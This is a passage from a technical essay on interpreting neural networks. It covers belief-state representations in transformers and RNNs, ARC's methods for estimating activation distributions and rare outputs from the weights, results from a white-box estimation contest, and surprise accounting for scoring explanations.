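An observer who sees only symbols can't know the state of the source, so the best available summary of the past is a probability for each state, called a belief. Suppose a source has two states, A and B, and stays in its present state with probability 0.9. State A emits the symbol a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. Let p be the belief in A just before a symbol arrives. If the symbol is a, Bayes' rule gives

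q = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

and allowing for a possible change of state gives the next belief, 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). Starting from 0.5, the belief develops like this:

| Symbols so far | Belief in A | Probability that the next symbol is a |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| a, a, a | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| a, b | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| a, a, a, b | 0.59 | 0.55 |

This observer can be described with two clusters, "probably A" and "probably B". If the average belief in the first cluster is 0.8, the description assigns a probability of 0.68 to a as the next symbol, whether the observer has seen one a or three. The exact values are 0.64 and 0.72, so the two-cluster description predicts the next symbol very well, with an added loss of only about 0.003 nats.

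The two-cluster description is wrong as an account of the mechanism. After one *a*, a following *b* moves the observer to "probably B", but after three, it leaves the observer in "probably A". This difference looks random under the two-cluster description because the cluster label discards the exact belief that causes it.

This observer would also pass a swap test. Swapping the beliefs after "a" and after "a, a, a" changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about 0.01, while swapping the beliefs after three a's and after three b's changes it by about 0.4. The ratio is over 30 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 for the easy transformers. We should therefore expect a clear result in a swap test even from a network with no discrete states, provided that its beliefs usually lie well to one side or the other.

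### Beliefs in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the whole belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state, instead of a label. Their main data source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. They computed the exact belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activation vectors to these points.

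The exact beliefs form a fractal, as John and David explain in *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure*. Each of the three symbols has its own update rule, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller region inside it. The set of possible beliefs about the three hidden states is therefore infinite and consists of three shrunken and distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

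The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A linear map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked almost as well on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief went with which input, every activation mapped to the middle of the triangle. The high dimension of the vectors therefore didn't create the pattern. But in Mess3 the belief can be calculated from the probabilities of the next symbol, so any network that predicts well has to carry this information up to its output.

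Their second source gives stronger evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of this source can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits. The researchers found these distinctions only when they combined the activations from all layers. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the represented beliefs to compute new ones.

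Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer arrives at its beliefs. The attention module can't update a belief one symbol at a time, because it processes all positions in parallel. Instead, it approximates

base rates + Σₛ ( P(state now | symbol at position s) − base rates )

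Each earlier symbol adds the shift it would cause on its own, and the shift shrinks with distance. In one of the sources, it falls to 55 per cent of its size with each further position, so a symbol three places back counts about a sixth as much as the current one. The MLP then transforms the sum into approximately the right belief.

The theory also made a falsifiable prediction that, for some settings of the source, a symbol's influence should alternate between positive and negative with distance. One attention head can't produce this pattern, because attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did worse on such sources, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is much better evidence about mechanism than a match between two transition tables, because the transformer computes each belief directly from the earlier symbols instead of stepping from state to state.

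Exact Bayesian beliefs only approximate what the network represents. In 16 runs by Farrugia-Roberts, the match with the exact beliefs improved steadily over 10 million updates. In one run of 100 million updates, the match stopped improving, got somewhat worse and then appeared to level off. A finite transformer can't compute these beliefs exactly, so it may learn a similar representation that it can compute.

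Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on a process that no HMM with finitely many states can generate, but that two continuous coordinates are enough to describe. The networks' activations matched this continuous description far better than they matched beliefs from a finite approximation.

Riechers and colleagues also found that randomly initialised networks matched the beliefs poorly, whereas X's untrained networks matched them about as well as the trained ones. Differences between the sources probably explain much of this. In the source that Shai and colleagues used, a state persists with probability 0.9, so older symbols matter more and a network that mostly passes on the latest symbol does badly. In X's source, a linear formula based on the last four symbols predicted the beliefs at least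 as well as the trained activations did. So the untrained control is most informative when the beliefs depend on many past symbols.

### Do language models hold such beliefs?

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles like these in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the true states. Groups of sparse autoencoder features can fill a triangle without representing a mixture of its corners. The main test was therefore whether a point's position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed in at least one setting, compared with none of three groups made from random features.

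Only one of the five groups also had support from steering. Its corners seem to represent third-, first- and second-person text. However, it passed the prediction test only near the corners. A single feature did better in the interior, where a graded belief should matter most, so the result is suggestive at best. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer case in Llama 3.2, which infers the distribution of a series of numbers in its prompt. The model's activations trace curved surfaces as its estimate changes, but the hidden variable in this case is itself continuous.

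### Recurrent networks that imitate an HMM

Recurrent networks are a more natural place than transformers to look for discrete states, because they carry a hidden vector from one step to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as an HMM's output. The obvious way for a network to do this would be to have one stable fixed point per hidden state, with noise occasionally moving it from one to another.

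The trained networks had only one resting point, and their activity always settled there in the absence of noise. With noise, it circled along closed orbits, lingering in slow regions and moving quickly between them. Each slow region favoured one output. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of states in a chain-like source from two to five, the network produced the finer gradations by changing how the output layer read the position on the orbit, without adding slow regions.

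In the network trained on two states, specific neurons cause the switching. Two groups, about 70 neurons in total, accumulate noise, and each group drives three "kick neurons" that start a transition. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network's activity in its current region, and doubling their output made it overshoot the next region. Removing the noise that reached the accumulating neurons also trapped the activity, while changes to other neurons left the switching intact.

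For the two-state source, one could still reasonably call the two slow regions states. But an HMM's chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, whereas this network's chance depends on how much noise it has accumulated, and its switching is roughly periodic. Three of the four measures the researchers used to compare outputs depend only on single symbols or neighbouring pairs, so this difference would hardly affect them. The distribution of how long each stay lasts would be a more sensitive test.

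Some recurrent networks do have discrete states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) examined networks that had learned simple rule-based languages, which a machine with a few states can recognise exactly. When the experimenters added noise to an activation vector inside a cluster, the network returned to the expected sequence of clusters as it read further symbols. Unlike in the belief example above, the current cluster and the next symbol determine the next cluster, regardless of where the vector lies within the current one.

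### When a coarse description is enough

A description can be useful without matching the mechanism. If swapping one activation vector for another in the same cluster barely changes the output, the cluster labels are enough to predict it, and four labels are much easier to work with than a 64-number vector. Kolen accepted a version of this argument in *Fool's Gold*, even while attacking the extraction of state machines from recurrent networks. An engineer who trains a network only to obtain a state machine, then discards the network, doesn't need to care how the network worked.

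Kolen's objection concerns claims about the network itself. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The records from wheels of different speeds form a language at one level of grammatical complexity. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the records form a language at a higher level. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the complexity depends partly on the observer's choice of regions, and using K-means with K = 4 is also such a choice.

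The usefulness of a coarse description also depends on which output the swap test measured. In the belief example, observers who have seen one a and three a's make nearly the same prediction for the next symbol, but a single b puts them in different clusters. To test whether a description holds over several symbols, researchers could swap the vectors at a layer whose output still affects later positions, then compare the predictions after several more symbols. They could also add an untrained control to almost any of these models, including the layer-wise HMM of the CIFAR-10 classifier, with little extra work by fitting the same model to a network with random weights.

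## Distributions computed from the weights and explanations scored in bits

To fit an HMM, a mixture or a diffusion model, researchers first run a network on many inputs and record its activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, instead calculates the distribution of activations from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. It starts with an input distribution given by a formula, works out how the first layer changes it, then how the second layer changes the result, and so on to the output.

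ARC wants to estimate the probability of harmful outputs that are too rare to turn up in any test. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output only if it is large in 20 particular directions at once. If one input in a hundred gives a large value in each direction, and the directions are independent, the probability that a random input is flagged is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low to find such an input by sampling.

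### Presuming independence

That multiplication relies on the assumption that the quantities are independent. Under what ARC calls the presumption of independence, quantities are treated as independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians often reason this way informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because nobody has found a pattern that would favour or disfavour zeros. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can turn out wrong when someone notices more structure.

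A network with two hidden neurons shows what the rule gets right and wrong. The neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, |x|. If x follows a standard normal distribution, each neuron has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

Means add up whether or not the neurons are related, so the output's mean is 0.798, which is correct. Variances add up only for unrelated neurons. Presuming independence gives 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, but the two neurons are closely related, since one is silent whenever the other is active. Their product is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Adding this covariance twice gives

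0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363

which is the true variance of |x|. Pointing out one relationship has turned a bad estimate into an exact one, and the weights alone were enough to find it.

### From one layer to the next

For a larger network, one needs a family of distributions to describe each layer and a rule for getting from one layer's description to the next. The simplest family in ARC's document is the multivariate Gaussian, which consists of a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes these to Wμ and WΣWᵀ, with no error. The ReLU is harder. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, its output has mean

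m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s)

where φ is the bell curve and Φ the area to its left, and there are similar formulas for the covariances. The outputs themselves aren't Gaussian, but the method ignores this and carries on with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which is also the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

With one hidden layer, nothing goes wrong. The inputs to the ReLUs are exactly Gaussian whatever the weights are, so the formulas hold for trained networks too. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact expressions for the mean and variance of such a network's output and checks them against samples. (A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain fully connected network.)

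The errors begin at the second nonlinear step. Suppose the next layer checks whether |x| exceeds 3, which is true for 0.27 per cent of inputs. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.013 per cent, about 20 times too low. With the wrong variance of 0.682, it gives 0.38 per cent, which happens to be much closer. So a more accurate description of one layer can give a worse estimate at the next. The same problem occurred on a larger scale in ARC's 2026 contest.

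ARC also proposed a generative relative of the sparse autoencoder. It samples an activation vector by drawing a strength for each of m features independently and adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. ARC would choose each layer's features by minimising a bound on the KL divergence from the distribution implied by the previous layer's model, so rare inputs could influence the features without appearing in a sample. But the divergence is an average, and a feature that matters for one input in a billion hardly changes it. ARC needs a measure that gives such features more weight, and lists finding one as an open problem.

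### The same calculation twice

In *Estimating Tail Risk*, ARC itself calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed. Its main example uses a function h that gives 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, in a pattern so complicated that it looks random. The first layer outputs x and h(x). The second layer recomputes h(x) from x and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1.

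The dependence of h(x) on x is too complicated for a model of the first layer's activations to represent, so the model treats h(x) as a coin flip independent of x. When the second layer recomputes h(x), the model therefore treats the result as a second, independent coin flip. This gives an estimated probability of 0.5 that the two values agree, although the true probability is 1.

An HMM fitted to recorded activations would correctly assign probability 1 to an output of 1, because every recorded output is 1, but it would not represent the reason for that output. The calculation from the weights uses no recorded outputs that could correct it, so its failure is more informative. It shows that the description of the first layer lacks something the network relies on.

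To fix this, ARC suggests recognizing that both layers perform the same calculation and using a single coin flip for both. This requires a joint model of all the layers, because separate models of each layer cannot represent that values in different layers come from the same calculation.

ARC sees a dilemma in building such a joint model. A network can contain checks, like the comparison of the two h values, that always pass on real inputs. If the model gives some probability to combinations of activations that no input could produce, it would predict that these checks sometimes fail, and its predictions about everything that depends on them would be wrong.

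Suppose instead that the model allows only combinations of activations that some input produces. It then amounts to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is exactly right for that distribution. But this restriction rules out sensible guesses. For example, consider a function on N inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on a single input, where finding out which is computationally infeasible. The sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). The restricted model's estimate can be nonzero only if its distribution includes the input where the function is 1. Nobody can find that input, so in practice the estimate has to be 0.

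ARC's tentative solution is to replace the distribution with a list of means, covariances and similar quantities, without requiring that any single distribution match them all. The list would still give estimates, but it would no longer be a generative model, because there would be no distribution to sample from.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks of width n with weights drawn from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. Given the weights of one such network, the task is to estimate its average output over standard normal inputs.

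Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the Gaussian description. Cumulants are a series of summary statistics, starting with the means (first order) and the variances and covariances (second order). A third-order cumulant measures how three neurons vary together beyond what their pairwise relations imply. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer.

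To get through an activation function f, it expands f in polynomials suited to a Gaussian (Hermite polynomials). If two neurons have Gaussian inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

Σₖ (1/k!) · aₖ · bₖ · cᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where aₖ and bₖ are the coefficients of f for the two neurons. In the |x| example, the inputs x and −x have c = −1, and the first two terms are −0.250 and +0.080. They add up to −0.170, compared with the exact −0.159. In a wide random network, two different neurons have a covariance of only about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, so each further power of c makes a term about 16 times smaller, and a few terms are enough. A neuron's relation to itself does not shrink in this way, and Wu and colleagues had to treat it separately. Without that correction and one other, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

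Sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² with about 1/ε² runs of the network. In a network of width n, each run takes about n² steps per layer, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, their basic algorithm also takes time proportional to n²/ε². A version that stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. The proof of this speedup requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, that is roughly the error sampling reaches with 65,000 runs. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLUs.

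The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with samples from 17 billion inputs as the reference. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by these factors at equal computation:

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time, and attributes this to ARC not having optimised the code for real hardware.

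The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became the small probability that it does. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling estimates probabilities below about 1 in 5,700 less accurately than guessing zero. The third-order method had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times smaller than this threshold.

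### A contest with sampling

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants estimate the average final-layer activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

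Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary samples. AIcrowd reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. Many used carefully arranged sets of inputs instead of random ones. The contestant James Henry surveyed the published entries in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). One of the strongest calculations from the weights alone had 7.94 times the error of an arranged set of inputs on the same networks. Another entry by the same team calculated the activity of the first nine layers and used the result to correct a sampled estimate, which lowered the estimate's error by 17.6 per cent.

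Depth explains much of the result. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tested ARC's second-order method, which tracks means and covariances, and found its error about 39 times that of a sampling entry of Henry's own. The natural suspicion is that a Gaussian description is too crude, but a single step of the method, starting from the true mean and covariance at the layer before, had an error of only 0.0000012. The damage came from chaining 32 such steps. Henry then reran the chain while resetting part of the description to its true value at every layer:

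| Reset at every layer | Mean squared error at the last layer (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Means | 1.6 |
| Covariances | 100 |

Correcting the covariances made the estimate worse because their errors had partly cancelled the errors in the means. As in the |x| example, improving one part of the description made the whole less accurate. Henry got better results by fitting corrections to the inaccurate states the chain itself produced, which cut the error about eightfold. But those corrections used statistics from a small sample of real inputs, so the improved method no longer worked from the weights alone.

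The organisers said they made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which lowers the conjectured limit by a factor of 512 for third-order cumulants (K = 3). *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes a third-order entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September 2026. It scored about 200 times better than pure sampling, and its error was about 185 times lower than that of ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances.

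Phase 2 therefore supports the theorem about wide networks, but the organisers had chosen a network shape that suits the method. Phase 1 shows that a method with full access to the weights can still do worse than running the network, even when the weights have no structure to discover.

### What training changes

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related numbers with random weights. Such sums are nearly Gaussian, so the low-order cumulants hold almost all the information. Training can tune the weights to a pattern across many neurons, and such a pattern may appear only in high-order cumulants. At width 256, the sixth-order cumulants form a table of about 280 trillion entries, many of them duplicates. An algorithm can't track them all, so it needs a way to identify the ones that matter.

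ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice", updated at every step of training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the rule for updating the advice is the inductive step. That rule doesn't exist yet. One idea is to find a more structured distribution that the trained weights could plausibly have come from, so that the rest of the weights can be treated as random.

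ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the general goal as the matching sampling principle. The principle asserts that for any network and any tolerance ε, there is an explanation, at most about as long as the list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as 1/ε² samples would, in the same time. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC illustrates with an example but doesn't formally define. In the example, an algorithm has some reason to expect an average output of 0, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic algorithm has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has been given no reason why the unchecked inputs should resemble the checked ones.

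Results on trained networks are modest. ARC reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained and a further nonlinear function is applied to the output. For a small transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers, an ARC draft estimated the accuracy much more closely than formal proofs could, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts. *Estimating Tail Risk* says that ARC's methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws suspicious inputs more often and corrects for this. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that methods using the weights beat naive sampling. ARC has also released a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *algzoo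 uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*.

### Two bets and their odds

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) on coming back as ARC's executive director. Christiano writes that the programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can find a network, a similar search can find the reasons it works. Christiano puts this at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman in every area makes ARC's work obsolete. If the approach fails,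 Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

One objection to the second bet comes from complexity theory. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. ARC accepts this but replies that it doesn't need to handle arbitrary programs. It argues that training is an efficient process that selected the weights, so whatever information made them special was available during training, and an explanation built up alongside training could use it. The reply shows that the information was available, but it doesn't show that anyone can put it into a usable form, since gradient descent never needs to represent why a change to the weights lowers the loss.

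Training may also succeed partly by luck. ARC considers a procedure that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. There is no short reason why that setting is unusual. ARC allows the explanation to assert this without deriving it, because an algorithm that tracked the selection would have this information. This is a reasonable way to get correct estimates, but it stretches the meaning of "explanation" a good deal.

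A more practical difficulty is that every calculation above starts from a formula for the inputs, and no formula exists for the text people send to a language model. Wu and colleagues list distributions known only through examples as an open challenge. Christiano's list of ambitious goals includes separating what a network has learned about the world from the computation that uses it, which would be one way to deal with real data. Until someone manages this, a distribution computed from a language model's weights would describe its activity on inputs it never receives. Models fitted to recorded activations don't have this problem.

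Even if ARC's approach succeeds completely, it might not help anyone understand a network. ARC expects that explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and it intends them as input to an algorithm.

### Surprise accounting

If people can't judge an explanation by reading it, they need another way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC's proposal, surprise accounting, measures both the explanation and what it leaves unexplained in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The formula is

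total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

and the best explanation is the one with the lowest total.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, which needs an explanation.

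With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits.

The next step is to notice that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

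The NOT gates also follow a pattern. ARC pairs every gate input in the top half with the corresponding one in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT, so the two values are always opposite. In later layers, either both have a NOT or neither does. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between paired values starts at −1 and halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. When one half outputs FALSE, the other is therefore slightly more likely to output TRUE, which raises the probability of a final TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs and takes 15 bits to describe, which brings the explanation to 16 bits. The 256 outputs still have a surprise of about 91.17 bits, so the total is about 107.17 bits, barely lower than without the pattern.

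The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, at 1 bit each. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, they make the bottom half the negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE and 0 bits of surprise remain. The total is 16 + 7 + 0 = 23 bits.

| What the explanation includes | Its cost | Surprise left | Total |
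|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The middle rows show that the pattern of NOT gates, which is essential to the final answer, looks nearly worthless until someone finds the pattern of AND and OR gates. An automatic search for explanations that kept only clear improvements might discard the NOT pattern.

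### Lookup tables and hidden Markov models

Under surprise accounting, a list of the facts a network has memorised is a poor explanation of its answers only if there is a better one. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. With no explanation, its answers have a surprise of 1,000 bits. A table of the answers leaves no surprise but takes 1,000 bits to write down, so the total is the same. If a 50-bit rule predicts 95 per cent of the answers, the remaining surprise is about 286 bits and the total is about 336, so the rule is a better explanation. If the answers follow no rule, no explanation has a lower total than the table, and ARC accepts the table as good enough.

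The HMM of the CIFAR-10 classifier, which assigned each layer one of 40 states, is a harder case. It has about 406,000 fitted parameters, and surprise accounting includes the bits needed to specify free parameters in an explanation's total. The number of bits per parameter depends on how precisely each one has to be stated. ARC notes that the surprise accounting total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which assigns about 7.8 bits to each parameter for 50,000 images. At that rate, the HMM's parameters would take about 3.2 million bits.

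Whether that is a lot of bits depends on the phenomenon being explained. If the aim is to explain which of ten classes the network assigns to each of the 50,000 images, the HMM is a far worse explanation than a lookup table. A table of the network's answers takes about 166,000 bits. The HMM takes 19 times as many, and it still can't predict an answer without the network's activations.

If the aim is instead to explain the 250 million activations in the five large layers, the HMM needs to save more than about 0.013 bits per activation, compared with a model that has no states, to offset the bits needed to describe it. It almost certainly does, because knowing which of 40 clusters an image belongs to helps predict the activations of most neurons. The same fitted model can therefore be a good explanation of how activity is distributed and a very bad explanation of what the network does. People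 who present a generative model of activations as an explanation should state which of the two they are trying to explain.

### How to count the cost

The circuit example also shows a weakness in the accounting. The circuit has 15 gates, each either AND or OR, and 30 gate inputs, each with or without a NOT, so 45 yes-or-no choices describe it completely. Someone could give those 45 choices as the explanation and then work through all 256 inputs. Under ARC's method of counting, this explanation would take 45 bits and leave no surprise. It would score better than the explanations that total 107 bits, although it only restates what the gates are and that they output TRUE. Lillicrap and Kording objected to the same kind of answer when they criticized explaining a network by pointing to its weights.

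The baseline of 256 bits is questionable for a related reason. It treats the outputs for different inputs as separate coin flips, but a single circuit produces all of them, and only 2⁴⁵ circuits have this shape. A randomly chosen circuit must be much more likely to output TRUE everywhere than 256 coins are to all land heads.

The description by 45 choices is short but requires a full run through every input, which is easy for 256 inputs and impossible for a language model. So an explanation's score should probably also count the computation needed to derive the phenomenon from it. The matching sampling principle accounts for this computation by limiting the algorithm's running time. But it does not penalize an explanation's length up to roughly the size of the network, whereas surprise accounting penalizes every bit.

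Under the first version of the matching sampling principle, an explanation could cheat by stating the network's average output, which takes only a few digits. ARC prevented this by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Surprise accounting also prevents such cheating, because an unexplained assertion that the circuit always outputs TRUE is as surprising as the fact itself.

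ARC also considered requiring the algorithm to verify the explanation instead of trusting it, which would multiply the required running time by the number of weights. *Competing with sampling* rejects this requirement, partly because the extra running time would be impractical, and relies on the process that produced the explanation to make it accurate.

It is also unclear how many bits surprise accounting should assign to a distribution computed from the weights. ARC describes an explanation's surprise both as its number of free parameters and as the number of times it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. A covariance matrix calculated from the weights has no free parameters, so under the first description it adds no surprise. But the calculation uses every weight, and in the circuit example each fact about a gate counted as one bit. For a random network, the surprise should be close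 to zero, since the estimate would have worked about as well with almost any other weights. For a trained network, some facts about the weights are special and others are not, and surprise accounting has no general rule for separating them.

ARC proposes deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into the phenomenon. It knows that 23 bits is about right for the circuit because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, then copying and negating it. With gradient descent, there is no comparable record of how many bits of selection were applied, so ARC wants to optimise the explanation in parallel with training.

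### A network as an infinite tree

A probabilistic model can also match a network exactly and explain very little. In a network whose neurons use the sigmoid function σ, each neuron's value is between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that a hidden yes-or-no variable is on. Suppose one such variable is on with probability 0.5 and feeds a second one with weight 4. The second is on with probability σ(4) = 0.982 if the first is on and σ(0) = 0.5 if it is off, or 0.741 on average. The network's forward pass instead applies σ to the average input and gets σ(4 × 0.5) = 0.881, which only approximates the correct probability. The two agree if the first variable is replaced with infinitely many independent copies that share the weight equally, because the average of many copies hardly varies. With two copies, the correct probability is 0.811, with 100 it is 0.879, and in the limit it is 0.881.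 Each copy needs its own copies of everything that feeds into it, so the full model is an infinite tree. The forward pass carries out exact inference in this graphical model for any weights, trained or random. But the tree's parameters are the network's own weights, so it doesn't compress the network. Its randomness also has a different source. In ARC's models and fitted HMMs, randomness comes from differences between inputs, while in the tree the input is fixed and the hidden variables are random by construction.
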